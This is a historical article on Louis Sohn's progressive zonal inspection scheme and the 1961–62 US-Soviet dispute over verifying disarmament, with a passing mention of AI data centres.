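# Progressive zonal inspection: the 1962 plan to verify disarmament zone by zone, and its use for AI data centres

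## The dispute over inspecting the weapons that states keep

Progressive zonal inspection was a plan for checking that states disarm as promised. Each state would divide its territory into an agreed number of zones. As it gave up its weapons, international inspectors would gain access to one zone after another, until they could inspect the whole country at the end of disarmament. The American lawyer Louis Sohn promoted the idea, and on 18 April 1962 the United States included a version of it in the outline of a disarmament treaty.

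The plan was a compromise in a dispute between the United States and the Soviet Union that began in 1946. They disagreed about whether inspectors could examine only the weapons a state destroyed or also the weapons it kept. A similar question arises with AI data centres, whose owners may be willing to prove that they respect a limit but unwilling to show everything their machines do.

### General and complete disarmament

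The treaty was meant to bring about "general and complete disarmament". States would abolish their armies, navies and air forces, and would keep only the men and light weapons they needed for order at home. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, proposed such a plan to the United Nations General Assembly on 18 September 1959, one day after the British foreign secretary, Selwyn Lloyd, had outlined a three-stage plan. Khrushchev's plan also had three stages, which he wanted to complete in four years. States would disband the last of their armed forces in the second stage and destroy their nuclear weapons and missiles in the third.

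Disarmament would happen in stages, since no government would give up all its weapons in a single day. For several years each state would hold a shrinking arsenal, and its rivals would want to know how large that arsenal still was. Khrushchev's plan gave them little help, because control would match the disarmament measures under way at the time, and inspectors would get free access to everything only once disarmament was complete.

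The General Assembly adopted the goal that November, and in March 1960 a committee of five Western and five Communist states began negotiating in Geneva. The Soviet delegation walked out in June. After a year and a half without a conference, the General Assembly endorsed a larger body, the Eighteen-Nation Committee, which added eight states from outside the two blocs. It opened in Geneva in March 1962 with seventeen states attending, because France did not take its seat.

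### What inspectors at a bonfire can count

Suppose a state declares that it owns 1,000 missiles and burns 300 of them in front of inspectors. The inspectors can count the 300, but they cannot know whether 700 or 900 remain, because the state could have hidden 200 missiles when it made its declaration, or declared its stock honestly and then built 200 more in a factory closed to inspectors.

The 200 extra missiles hardly matter at first, but they matter more with every round of disarmament. Suppose a rival really did own 1,000, and both sides destroy 300 at a time. The balance goes from 1,200 against 1,000 to 900 against 700, then to 600 against 400, then to 300 against 100. When both have destroyed everything they declared, the cheat has 200 missiles and the honest state has none. Finkelstein (1962), in *Arms inspection*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, concluded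 that inspection could perhaps be light in the first stage, when only a very large violation would upset the military balance, but would have to become rigorous later, when even small violations would give an advantage.

Some cuts can't be verified without checking what remains. If a treaty requires both sides to destroy 30 per cent of their missiles, inspectors need to know how many each side had at the start, and Finkelstein asked whether the declared totals would have to be reliably confirmed before the cutting began. If a treaty limits each army to a fixed number of soldiers, inspectors have to count the soldiers who stay, because the number who leave doesn't show whether the army is within its limit. This was awkward for the Soviet side, since its own plans also set fixed ceilings for the armed forces.

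### The McCloy-Zorin principles and the missing sentence

While there was no conference, the two powers negotiated over what a future one should aim at. John McCloy, President Kennedy's disarmament adviser, met Valerian Zorin, the Soviet ambassador to the United Nations, in Washington, Moscow and New York between June and September 1961. The first round went badly. According to the State Department's *Telegram 5878 to Certain Diplomatic Missions, June 30*, the Soviet side complained that the Americans would not accept time limits for the whole programme, and feared that they wanted to shift attention to "isolated measures which will involve control over armaments".

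By 18 September Zorin had nonetheless accepted the entire American draft except for one sentence. That sentence, which applied to the 700 missiles, required verification to show both that the agreed reductions took place and that the forces and arms a state retained did not exceed the agreed levels at any stage.

In *Telegram From the Mission to the United Nations*, McCloy and his fellow negotiator Arthur Dean advised Kennedy to drop the sentence. They thought that refusing to do so, after the Soviet Union had accepted so much American language, would look like a pretext for avoiding agreement. A joint statement would also end the Soviet monopoly on general and complete disarmament and "give it a distinctly American twist". The American demand would still appear in a letter from McCloy to Zorin, in a memorandum of the American position filed with the United Nations, and in the American disarmament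 plan, which was due within days.

Washington took the advice. On 20 September 1961, Zorin and Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador to the United Nations, gave the General Assembly eight principles in their *Joint Statement of Agreed Principles for Disarmament Negotiations*. States would keep only the non-nuclear arms they needed for internal order, and would supply men for a United Nations peace force. Disarmament would proceed in stages with fixed time limits, and each new stage would begin only after a review found that states had carried out the previous one and inspectors had verified it. No state should gain a military advantage at any point.

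Both governments could sign the sixth principle, on control, because each could read its own position in it. It makes the extent of control depend on the needs of verifying "the disarmament measures being carried out in each stage", which a Soviet reader could take to mean inspecting only the weapons being destroyed. An American reader could point to the same paragraph's demand for "firm assurance that all parties are honouring their obligations". If a state is obliged to keep no more than 700 missiles, it is hard to see how anyone could be assured of that without looking for others. The paragraph also provided for inspectors from a new International Disarmament Organization to have access without veto to all places "as necessary for the purpose of effective verification", but it did not define what was necessary.

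McCloy sent his letter the same day, with the text of the deleted sentence and an explanation of why the United States cared about it, and Zorin replied at once. NZPA-Reuter's *Agreement On Aim Of Arms Talks* reported that diplomatic circles in New York saw the joint statement as a major breakthrough. American officials were more cautious. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, had said on the telephone the day before that it was not a disarmament agreement or plan. Three weeks later, in *Telegram 913 to USUN, October 13*, the State Department wanted to avoid an "illusory impression" of wider agreement than existed.

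That impression did not last. In the General Assembly's committee on disarmament on 15 November, Zorin quoted McCloy's letter as proof that the United States had not moved. The United Nations' *First Committee, 1195th Meeting* (1961) records his speech and Stevenson's answer. Zorin said that the Soviet Union wanted strict international control over disarmament from the beginning, with inspectors free to go wherever their duties required. But it would not accept control over the forces and weapons that states retained, he said, because this would favour an aggressor and amount to "a legalized espionage system". He also complained that the inspection in the new American plan was out of proportion to the disarmament. As he read it, the first stage contained one practical measure of disarmament, a cut in American and Soviet forces to 2.1 million men each, and in return inspectors would examine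 all the remaining forces and armaments, the atomic industry and the means of delivering nuclear weapons.

Stevenson disputed that reading of the plan, which he said also included large cuts in conventional and nuclear armaments in the first stage. But his main answer concerned the weapons that states kept, since those were the ones that could be used in an attack. He argued that if inspectors watched only the destruction, they might see nothing but the scrapping of obsolete equipment, and states would "disarm in public while remaining perfectly free to rearm in private", so an arsenal could be larger at the end of the first stage than at the start.

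### The two slogans

Finkelstein's study sums up the dispute in two slogans. The Soviet one was "no more control than there is disarmament", and the Western one was "no more disarmament than there is control". Taken literally, they are compatible, and a schedule that advanced control and disarmament together ought to satisfy both sides. This is more or less the idea behind zonal inspection. Finkelstein doubted that reconciling the wording would settle the dispute, because the slogans reflected a real disagreement over what inspection was for.

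The difference went back to 1946, when each government wanted the other to make its concession first. Under the Baruch Plan, which the United States proposed that year, an international authority would own or manage all dangerous atomic activities, and the Americans would give up their bombs only when adequate control was working. The Soviet counter-proposal called for a ban on atomic weapons, the destruction of all stocks within three months and, within another six, national laws to punish violators. Later versions made clear that controls would begin only after the ban had taken effect.

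By 1961 the Soviet Union had moved somewhat closer to the Western position on inspection. Khrushchev had told the General Assembly in 1960 that he would accept the Western proposals on control if the West accepted his programme of disarmament. Soviet spokesmen explained that control could be unlimited once disarmament was complete, because states would then have nothing left to hide. The offer did not address the harder problem, which was the West's concern about the years before that point, when states would still have missiles and a reason to hide them.

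### What each side stood to lose

The West feared that it would disarm while the Soviet Union did not. Western weapons were hard to conceal, but the Soviet Union was a closed country, and American intelligence about its forces was incomplete and sometimes misleading. Troop numbers added to the worry. In *Letter from Gilpatric to McCloy, August 10*, written for the Defense Department in 1961, Gilpatric accepted the ceiling of 2.1 million men on condition that both sides approached it by "equitable, proportionate, and verified steps", and reminded McCloy that the United States was at a substantial disadvantage in conventional forces.

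Inspection would have deprived the Soviet Union of secrecy, which Finkelstein thought Soviet strategic strength depended on far more than Western strength did. Inspectors have to visit the remaining missiles to count them, and a list of missile sites is also a list of targets. Hidden missiles are harder to attack, and they would lose that protection once the inspectors reported. The United States had much less of this protection to begin with, so equal inspection would have weakened the Soviet Union more. The charge of espionage was good propaganda, but it also reflected a real military interest.

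Another obstacle was the nature of the Soviet regime. Finkelstein argued that secrecy was essential to how Communist states governed, and that the West was in effect asking the Soviet Union to accept the transformation of its own system for the sake of disarmament. He was not surprised that Moscow was in no hurry. American negotiators had seen signs of this fear before. In April 1957 Harold Stassen, who led the American side in the London disarmament talks, told a meeting in Washington that the Soviets seemed ready for more inspection than before but recognised that opening up the country held dangers for their regime (*Memorandum of a Conversation, Department of State, Washington, April 20, 1957*, 1957).

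Finkelstein thought that even an open society like the United States might object to inspectors who could compromise its industrial and commercial secrets. He also noted that many other countries were reluctant to accept the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

It is unclear how far inspection was the real obstacle. A Soviet plan of March 1956 for cutting conventional forces had offered inspectors access to military units, depots, bases and arms factories. This was close to the control over retained armaments that Zorin later rejected, so the Soviet objection was not a fixed principle. Finkelstein suspected that at various points both governments had chosen to argue about inspection, which is abstract, because they were unwilling to bargain about which weapons to give up. He still thought the conflict was real. Whenever the negotiators discussed details, as they did over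 a nuclear test ban and surprise attack, they disagreed about inspection.

### The fixed inspection zones of 1957 and 1958

Zonal inspection differs from the "inspection zones" proposed a few years earlier, which were particular regions that the powers would open to aerial photography, mainly to guard against surprise attack. In November 1956 the Soviet Union proposed a belt reaching 800 kilometres either side of the line between the two alliances in Europe. In 1957 the United States answered with a European zone further east and a second zone covering parts of Siberia and Alaska, and in 1958 it proposed an Arctic zone. Stassen told the State Department meeting that he had described the European zone by latitude and longitude, so that its centre lay in the area of Vienna and Stockholm and not on the dividing line in Germany. The powers bargained over whose territory fell inside. The Soviet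 belt took in much of NATO's defences and little Soviet soil, and in August 1957, as TIME reported, Zorin complained that the American zones left out United States bases in Asia and Africa. With a fixed zone, a government also knows in advance where nobody will look, so the zone is of little use for finding out how many missiles a whole country has kept. In progressive zonal inspection, each state would draw the zones itself, they would cover all of its territory, and the inspectors would open more of them as disarmament went on.

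## Louis Sohn's proposal to disarm and inspect by territory

Louis Sohn, who taught law at Harvard, and Grenville Clark, a New York lawyer, wrote *World Peace Through World Law*, first published in 1958, which redrafted the United Nations Charter so that the organisation could enforce complete disarmament on every state. Sohn was also interested in how a disarmament agreement would work once signed, and in autumn 1960 the journal *Daedalus* published his essay on adjudication and enforcement in arms control. His proposal to divide each country into regions was much more modest than the book's. It needed no new charter, only an agreement about which weapons should be removed first and who should choose them.

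### Moscow and Harvard, 1960 and 1961

Sohn probably developed the idea in 1960, when the American Academy of Arts and Sciences held a summer study on arms control. His chapter "Phasing of Arms Reduction: The Territorial Method" appeared in Frisch's *Arms reduction* (1961), a collection of papers that grew out of the study's discussions.

By then Sohn had already taken the idea to Moscow, where the sixth Pugwash conference met from 27 November to 5 December 1960. The Pugwash conferences brought together scientists from both blocs, and Sohn was one of two lawyers at this meeting of 75 scientists from 15 countries. He presented four proposals and afterwards described one of them to The Harvard Crimson, the university's student newspaper. Each side would divide its armaments equally among several sharply defined regions. About every six months, each side would choose one of its rival's regions,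 and the rival would disarm that region under inspection. Other rules would stop a state from moving arms between regions after the initial division. Sohn thought this removed the danger of cheating, since the rival might always pick the region where a state had put too many weapons.

He came home convinced that the Russians were serious about disarmament. John Edsall, a Harvard biochemist who had also attended, agreed that they were sincere but said they had not thoroughly examined how an effective inspection system would work. Neither man reported a Soviet reaction to the plan to disarm by region.

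In March 1961 Sohn gave a talk to the Hillel Round Table of World Affairs, this time specifying the number of regions. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Sohn Discusses Arms Control*, each country would distribute its arms over ten equal territories, and the other country would choose one for complete disarmament under full control. He offered this in answer to the Soviet demand that control should grow in proportion to disarmament. A state that had given up a tenth of its arms would have opened a tenth of its territory. With a selection every six months, ten territories would take about five years, a year longer than Khrushchev had allowed for his whole plan.

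Sohn's scheme has no clear forerunner. Finkelstein called it ingenious and identified it with Sohn. The inspection zones of 1957 and 1958 left nothing for the other side to choose once the powers had agreed on a map. Sampling was much older. Factories had long used it to control quality, and Melman's *Inspection for Disarmament* (1958) had a chapter on using it to check a disarmament treaty. Sohn added the idea of making the sample a piece of territory and letting the rival pick it. In the House of Commons in February 1962, however, the Labour member Christopher Mayhew credited the idea of a "spot check" to "a Scandinavian expert". The minister who answered him presumed that he meant Sohn, but Sohn had come to the United States from Poland, so Mayhew was either wrong about his origins or thinking of somebody else.

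### Disarming a zone or checking a zone

Sohn's name became attached to two schemes. In territorial disarmament, the scheme he described in Moscow and at Harvard, a state keeps its weapons until its rival selects a zone, and then gives up all the weapons in that zone. In zonal inspection, the state reduces its weapons throughout the country by an agreed percentage. Inspectors then visit the selected zone only to check whether the number of weapons left there matches the number the state has declared.

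Suppose the state with 1,000 missiles has placed 100 in each of ten zones. Under territorial disarmament, the rival might name zone 7. Inspectors watch the state destroy the 100 missiles there, and they search the rest of the zone for undeclared ones. Six months later the rival names zone 2, and six months after that, zone 9. Once those zones are cleared too, the state has destroyed 300 missiles and emptied three zones. It still has 700 missiles in seven zones that no inspector has entered.

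Under zonal inspection, the state begins by destroying ten missiles in every zone, which leaves 90 in each. The rival names zone 7, and the inspectors check that it holds only 90 missiles. In the second round the state destroys another ten in every zone and opens zone 2, so inspectors should find 80 missiles in each of the two open zones. In the third round zone 9 opens, and each of the three should contain 70. The state has again destroyed 300 missiles and kept 700, but inspectors can now count 210 of the missiles it kept.

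| After selection | Destroyed, both schemes | Kept, both schemes | Kept missiles that inspectors can count: territorial disarmament | Kept missiles that inspectors can count: zonal inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 900 | 0 | 90 |
| 2 | 200 | 800 | 0 | 160 |
| 3 | 300 | 700 | 0 | 210 |

Both schemes open territory to inspectors in step with disarmament. Joseph Godber, a minister at the British Foreign Office, emphasised this in Geneva in April 1962, after a zonal plan had been put to the conference. According to the verbatim record of the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament, he said that inspectors would enter 10 per cent of the zones for 10 per cent of disarmament and 20 per cent for 20 per cent, and that the other side would choose the zones. He argued that this incorporated the Soviet principle that inspection should not run ahead of disarmament.

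The last two columns of the table show why the difference mattered to Moscow. Territorial disarmament comes close to respecting Zorin's refusal to accept control over retained weapons, because inspectors see only missiles the state is about to destroy. They learn about the other 700 indirectly. If three zones chosen by the rival each held the declared 100 missiles, the declaration is more believable for the other seven zones. Zonal inspection gives direct evidence about some retained weapons, as the Americans wanted, but it also reveals to the rival where 210 working missiles are.

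Territorial disarmament would also make inspection simpler. Finkelstein pointed out that a total ban is usually easier to check than a partial one, because finding a single forbidden item, such as one missile in a disarmed zone, proves a violation. If the state may keep 70 missiles in a zone, inspectors who find one still have to work out whether the state has more than 70 there.

However, Sohn's original plan would put a state at a serious military disadvantage, because it would leave one region, chosen by its enemy, completely undefended. If the state instead cut its forces by a tenth everywhere, every region would keep some. A rival could pick the region next to a disputed border, or the one around a capital, even if that region held no more weapons than any other.

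### One cuts and the other chooses

Sohn's claim about cheating uses the same reasoning as letting one child cut a cake and another choose a slice. The first child cuts evenly because the second will take the bigger slice. Under territorial disarmament, a state divides its arsenal among zones, and its rival picks the zone whose weapons must be destroyed. If the rival knows where the weapons are, it will pick the fullest zone, so the state loses least by spreading them evenly, with a tenth of its arsenal in each of ten zones.

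Suppose the owner ignores this and puts 460 missiles in one zone and 60 in each of the other nine. The rival selects the crowded zone, and the owner drops from 1,000 missiles to 540 in one round. The rival also started with 1,000 but spread them evenly, so it still has 900.

The argument works even if the two sides disagree about what each weapon is worth. The Soviet Union might value its missiles most, while the United States worried more about Soviet tanks. If the Soviet Union makes its zones equal by its own estimate, it loses a tenth of its strength in each round, whichever zone the Americans name. If the Americans name the zone that worries them most, they remove at least a tenth of the threat as they see it, because the most threatening of ten zones can't be below the average. Each country divides its own territory and chooses zones in the other's, so after every round each can believe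 that it has come out no worse than the other. This fits the principle in the 1961 joint statement that no state should gain a military advantage. The argument assumes that an arsenal is worth the sum of its parts, which isn't quite true when radars in one zone guide the fighters that defend another.

The bigger difficulty is that a child choosing a slice of cake can see the slices, but a rival that knows nothing about the zones has to pick blindly. If a country has put 460 missiles in one zone and 60 in each of the other nine, it has a one in ten chance of losing 460 missiles to the first pick and a nine in ten chance of losing 60. The average loss is 100, the same as with an even division, so the uneven division changes only the risk. After three blind picks, the country has a 70 per cent chance of keeping 820 missiles and a 30 per cent chance of keeping 420, whereas an even division would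 leave it with 700. A cautious government would avoid such a bet, but one planning an attack might find it attractive. Sohn's argument for equal zones therefore holds only if the government dislikes the risk or its rival can see something of what the zones contain.

In August 1962 the Inspection Study Group, a panel of officials from several American agencies, concluded that U.S. intelligence could probably check what the Soviet Union declared about its strategic aircraft, fixed missile launchers, major surface ships and missile submarines. It was weaker on mobile launchers and on the number of missiles, and a cheating state would most want to hide missiles. If each state also had to declare what was in every zone, its rival could at least use the declarations to choose which zones to inspect, and inspectors could check the declaration for each zone they opened.

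The cake argument is much weaker for zonal inspection, because the owner loses only the secrecy of the weapons in the zone its rival selects, not the weapons themselves. An honest state may still prefer to spread its missiles evenly, so that no single selection exposes too many of them. The risk that inspectors will count more missiles than it declared should deter a dishonest state. That risk depends on how many zones the inspectors open and how the state has distributed the extra weapons.

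### Keeping the weapons in their zones

Sohn wanted to ban moving arms between zones because a state that learned its rival had picked zone 7 could otherwise start moving missiles across that zone's boundary. A state able to do this would have no reason to divide its arms evenly among the zones.

The Inspection Study Group found that enforcing the ban by checking transport would take far more inspectors than any other task. It considered putting inspectors on every zonal boundary in the country but rejected this because it would take too many people. Instead, it advised sealing only the zone that the rival had selected. Inspectors should arrive soon after the zone was announced, and for a few hours no traffic should leave, with aircraft watching to make sure. All the inspectors could first help close off the zone and then move to their regular posts.

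Sealing one zone at a time is a weaker rule than Sohn's because it lets a state move weapons among the zones that are still closed. But the state would gain little from this if it had declared the contents of each zone and the seal went on quickly, since the rival might next pick the zone holding the extra missiles. The zones that inspectors had already searched are a greater worry. A state could move hidden missiles into one of them, expecting nobody to look there again, unless the zone stayed open to inspectors permanently.

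Limits on the number of inspections also give states a chance to cheat. Finkelstein quotes a warning by Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin, two American writers on arms control, that once inspectors have used up their samples for a month or a year, a state can safely violate the agreement until the next period begins. If the rival made a selection every six months, a state would know after each one that its closed zones would not be inspected for half a year. It could add missiles there in the meantime, but they would still be there at the next selection, and each selection would leave fewer closed zones to hide them in.

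The Study Group also warned that a state could abuse its right to draw its own zone boundaries. It called this "gerrymandering", after the American practice of drawing electoral districts to favour a party, and wanted agreed rules for designing zones that would balance this danger against the needs of efficient inspection. If zones only had to contain equal numbers of weapons, a state could run a boundary through a maze of railway junctions where transport would be hard to check. It could also put its weakest equipment in one zone, hoping its rival would know only the numbers.

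### British support in early 1962

By early 1962, before the Eighteen-Nation Committee met, British politicians were looking for a way round the Soviet complaint about espionage. Hansard (1962), the record of Parliament, has an exchange from 21 February in which Arthur Henderson, a Labour member, asked whether each agreed measure could be verified without probing into the weapons that remained. Godber said the government was studying this, but insisted that any system had to give complete confidence. Mayhew then brought up the spot check. He thought the Russian dislike of foreign inspectors went back centuries and was partly psychological, and that a spot check might reassure the West and have some chance of being acceptable to Moscow. Godber said the government would consider Sohn's suggestion too.

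In the same exchange a Conservative, Sir Godfrey Nicholson, asked ministers to say "verification" instead of "inspection", and Godber readily agreed. A month later the foreign secretary, Lord Home, made the same change of emphasis in Geneva. The Spectator's *Infernal Circle* (1962) suggested that the change might make no practical difference, because verifying a nuclear test ban would still mean sending teams to the sites of suspicious explosions. But it noted that Home was flexible about how the checking should be done, and that he had taken up an Indian suggestion that the teams might come from uncommitted countries.

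Home also endorsed Sohn's idea in Geneva on 20 March, when he told the conference that inspection by sampling held considerable promise. This account comes from a written reply in Hansard for 11 April by Edward Heath, who answered for the Foreign Office in the Commons. The Labour member Tom Driberg had asked about the "Sohn sampling scheme", and Heath described sampling as the essence of Sohn's proposals.

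That described zonal inspection fairly, but it left out the part of Sohn's plan in which the rival decided which weapons a state would lose. The British had endorsed a method of inspection, which negotiators could add to the cuts in forces and armaments that the Americans had already proposed. Territorial disarmament would have replaced those cuts, and the two governments would have had to start again on what each side should give up and when.

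Heath also reported that on 27 March Rusk had said the American government was ready to present detailed plans and had proposed a special sub-committee to study them. The Soviet delegation had shown no interest in the sub-committee and had not answered Home's inquiry about its views. There had been no chance to examine the scheme thoroughly or learn what other governments thought of it. A week after Heath's answer, the United States put a zonal scheme into its outline of a treaty.

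## The zonal clause in the American outline of April 1962

Arthur Dean, the American delegate in Geneva, presented the outline to the Eighteen-Nation Committee on 18 April 1962. It was not yet a draft treaty, and it left many details of inspection to an annex that negotiators would have to write later. The full text is in the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Blueprint for the Peace Race* (1962).

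In Stage I, the United States, the Soviet Union and some other states would cut ten categories of weapons by 30 per cent over three years, 10 per cent each year. The categories included heavy bombers, long-range missiles, tanks, artillery and warships. In Stage II, also three years long, the same states would give up half of what they had left. Stage III had no fixed length, and by its end states would keep only the non-nuclear weapons they needed for internal order.

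The rules for verifying these measures are in section G, paragraph 3 of Stage I. Subparagraph a covers the weapons a state gives up, b covers production and testing, and c covers the weapons the state keeps. Only subparagraph c mentions zones.

### Depots and factories

In the first part of each year, a state would place the weapons it was giving up in depots supervised by the International Disarmament Organization. In the second part, it would destroy them there or convert them to peaceful uses. Inspectors would check both operations. The Soviet Union did not object in principle to this kind of control, since Zorin had always accepted that inspectors should watch weapons being destroyed.

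For production, each state would declare the nature and location of all its factories and test sites, and inspectors would have access to the relevant sites wherever those were. The declaration would have to give the name, location and capacity of every plant that could make the uranium or plutonium used in bombs. Inspectors could therefore enter a declared missile factory in the first year, even if the surrounding land was closed to them.

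In October 1962, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency published *Toward a World Without War*, a pamphlet for the public. It explains that zones suited measures that inspectors could check by statistical sampling and auditing, such as cuts in arms or troops. The agency did not think zones could verify a halt in the production of bomb material, which would need separate procedures.

### Why the weapons that remained needed their own rule

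Subparagraph c would give assurance that states were not exceeding the agreed levels of arms and forces or secretly carrying out activities the treaty banned. It was essentially the same as the sentence McCloy had dropped from the joint statement seven months earlier.

The pamphlet defends the demand much as Stevenson had. Inspectors who only watched a country destroy 1,000 bombers could not tell whether these were 30 per cent of its force or obsolete models it had already replaced.

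The agency did not want inspectors to look at everything a state kept. The United States had also proposed that it and the Soviet Union each transfer 50,000 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium to peaceful uses. Inspectors would confirm the transfer but would have no right to examine the remaining uranium. Inspectors can check a fixed quantity at the handover, so the Americans needed to inspect retained weapons largely because they had chosen percentage cuts.

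Subparagraph c makes the extent of inspection depend on the amount of disarmament under way and on "the degree of risk" that violations would pose to the other parties. It then gives zones as one example of how this "might be accomplished". A government could therefore accept the rule and propose another way of applying it.

### How a zone would open

The first of the example's five numbered features is that all of a state's territory would be open to selection from the start of Stage I. No region could be permanently exempt, whereas the fixed inspection zones of 1957 and 1958 left most of each country exempt.

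Each state would divide its territory into an agreed number of "appropriate zones". At the beginning of each step (each year in Stage I), it would send the International Disarmament Organization a declaration of the total arms, forces and listed activities in each zone. The declaration would not show where in the zone they were. For example, a state might declare ten missiles in zone 37 without revealing whether they stood in a forest or beside a railway.

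Inspectors would then enter an agreed number of zones on an agreed timetable. Neither the inspected state nor any party "associated with it" could choose the zones, which presumably ruled out Britain choosing for the United States or Poland for the Soviet Union. The outline leaves open whether the other side would choose zones deliberately or by lot. According to the pamphlet, states would not know in advance which zones would be selected.

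Once a zone was selected, the state would have to declare exactly where its arms, forces and other agreed activities were. Inspectors could then compare what they found with the figure the state had declared before it knew the zone would be inspected. If it had declared ten missiles in zone 37 and had since sent one to a depot elsewhere, inspectors should find nine. If it was hiding five more in the zone, it could not change its declaration to fifteen, so it would have to keep the five hidden or move them out.

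Sealing was meant to prevent the second of these. While inspectors checked a zone, arrangements would be in place to guard against undeclared movements into or out of it. Declared movements could presumably continue, so an army could still supply its garrisons. The outline does not describe how the sealing would work. It would apply only to the selected zones, whereas Sohn had wanted to cover every movement between regions. A state could therefore still move missiles from one closed zone to another during the year, provided its next declaration was accurate.

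Inspectors would search the zone from the air and with mobile teams on the ground. Their access would be "free and unimpeded", but only for checking the agreed measures. This limit protected military and industrial secrets unrelated to disarmament. But a state could have insisted that a locked building was irrelevant while the inspectors suspected that it held missiles, and the outline doesn't specify who would settle such a dispute.

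An inspected zone would stay open while inspectors moved on to others, so a state could not later use it as a hiding place. By the end of Stage III, inspection would have reached every part of the state's territory.

The clause contains no penalty for a wrong count. The head of the International Disarmament Organization would report on inspections to a Control Council, whose permanent members would be the major powers. In the last three months of Stage I, the council would review whether states had kept their obligations. A permanent member that thought they had not could have the stage extended by up to three months. If it still objected after that, the Security Council would decide whether Stage II could begin. An American government that learned of extra missiles in zone 37 would therefore have had grounds to delay the next stage.

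### The coverage of 100 zones

The outline gives no percentage for the zones, only "an agreed number", both for the zones into which a state would divide itself and for those that inspectors would enter in Stage I. The pamphlet is hardly more definite and describes the other side selecting "a zone or zones" when the first 10 per cent cut took effect and additional zones with the next.

Godber introduced the one-for-one match between zones and disarmament after Dean had presented the outline. According to the record of the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament, Godber applied it to the zones "however many there would be", and thought that if Zorin was not satisfied with it, he was obliged to suggest an alternative.

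On Godber's reading, a state with 100 zones would open ten in each of the three years of Stage I. Stage II would remove half of the state's remaining weapons, raising the total cut from 30 to 65 per cent and the number of open zones from 30 to 65. If Stage II also advanced in three equal yearly steps, 11 or 12 zones would open each year. The last 35 would open during Stage III.

The table shows what the other side would know about a state that began with 1,000 missiles, spread evenly over its 100 zones, and reduced them on this schedule. It assumes that the state's declarations are honest and that the International Disarmament Organization passes them on. Under the outline, the organization's head would have to make inspection data available to the parties, following procedures set by the Control Council.

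| Point in the process | Zones with declared totals | Zones with known locations | Missiles kept | Kept missiles at known locations | Kept missiles in closed zones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of Stage I | 100 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| End of year 1 | 100 | 10 | 900 | 90 | 810 |
| End of year 2 | 100 | 20 | 800 | 160 | 640 |
| End of year 3 (end of Stage I) | 100 | 30 | 700 | 210 | 490 |
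| End of year 6 (end of Stage II) | 100 | 65 | 350 | about 228 | about 122 |
| End of Stage III | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The other side has the totals for every zone from the first day, so it can add up the declared arsenal at once, but it learns locations only as zones open. Inspectors still have to check the declared total, and by the end of Stage I they could have checked it directly in only 30 zones.

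If a state has destroyed a share *d* of its missiles and opened the same share of its zones, the other side can locate *d*(1 − *d*) of the original arsenal. This share rises slowly and peaks at a quarter, or 250 missiles out of 1,000, when half the missiles are gone. A government worried about a surprise attack would care more about the missiles in closed zones. These make up (1 − *d*)² of the original arsenal, because the state loses missiles and hiding places at the same time. By the end of Stage II, the state would still have 35 per cent of its original arsenal, but only about 12 per cent of the original arsenal would be in closed zones.

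Godber's match is difficult to apply because different weapons would be cut at different rates, so it isn't obvious what 10 per cent of disarmament means. By the end of Stage II a state would have destroyed 65 per cent of its tanks and heavy missiles, but only 50 per cent of the small arms and light aircraft added to the cuts in that stage. Negotiators would have had to choose one of these figures or devise an average before they could say how many zones to open. The outline avoids this difficulty by not specifying the numbers.

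Ten per cent of the zones might not cover 10 per cent of the country. According to the pamphlet, the same proportion of American and Soviet territory would be open to inspection at any time. But the outline requires only that the zones be appropriate. If states drew them to hold roughly equal numbers of weapons, a zone in an empty part of Siberia would be far larger than one around a cluster of bases. Inspectors could then open ten zones out of 100 and see about a tenth of the weapons but much more or much less than a tenth of the land.

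Godber also left out the second part of the American rule, the degree of risk. For example, 200 hidden missiles would add 57 per cent to the 350 left at the end of Stage II, and that risk might justify opening zones faster in the later years than weapons were being removed. This would have broken the Soviet principle Godber was trying to satisfy, but the American wording allowed it, because inspection had only to be "related to" the amount of disarmament, not equal to it.

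### How the zones entered the draft

The American disarmament programme that Kennedy took to the General Assembly on 25 September 1961 contained no zones. The State Department's text of it, *Freedom From War* (1961), calls for states to introduce verification progressively, and for the International Disarmament Organization to take on more functions as disarmament proceeds. But it requires verification to show that retained forces and arms "do not exceed agreed levels at any stage", and it offers no way for a state to avoid opening its whole territory at the beginning. In November, Zorin called this plan's inspection out of proportion.

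According to a note in the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record*, Foster created the Inspection Study Group in October 1961 to work out what inspection an earlier American arms control plan would need. The zones became an issue for senior officials in March 1962, two weeks before the Geneva conference opened.

On 1 March the Committee of Principals, made up of the heads of the departments concerned with disarmament, met to settle the American position. The president's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, and the White House aide Carl Kaysen wanted the delegation to have a definite view on inspection. *Memorandum from Kaysen for the Record, March 1* (Kaysen, 1962) notes that Paul Nitze of the Defense Department doubted whether his department could agree to a zonal system. The committee expected a report from its inspection subcommittee four days later.

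Foster explained the idea to Kennedy on 6 March. He called it "zonal random sampling" and thought it might need about 2,000 people at first. Everyone agreed to avoid numbers for the time being, according to the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record, March 7* (1962). They also rejected Foster's preferred plan for the first stage, which was to concentrate on the missiles and bombers that carried nuclear weapons, and chose a cut in all major arms. That probably made zones more useful, because inspectors checking everything from bombers to mortars would have to search whole areas, not just a short list of missile sites.

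Three days later the president settled on 30 per cent over three years. *Memorandum for the File, March 9* (Foster, 1962) records that he also allowed the delegation to discuss inspection by sampling with the Soviet side, "perhaps accompanied by progressive zonal techniques". Zones were still an optional addition to sampling.

In *Memorandum from Fisher to Kaysen, March 13*, Fisher, who worked under Foster, told the White House that negotiators could use a paper describing verification systems, but that seven passages the Defense Department had not yet cleared had to be "illustrative rather than definite". Fisher did not describe the seven passages, so they may not have been about zones. But the outline also presents its zones as an illustration, and "for example" would have been a convenient phrase for a proposal that Defense did not fully support.

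On 28 March, the day after Rusk offered detailed plans in Geneva, he and his colleagues discussed the deadlock at a National Security Council meeting. The State Department's *Memorandum of NSC Discussion, March 28* records the conclusion that the Soviet Union had said definitely that it would allow inspection only of discarded arms. Any new American plan would have to meet this objection to wider inspection, or at least appear to try.

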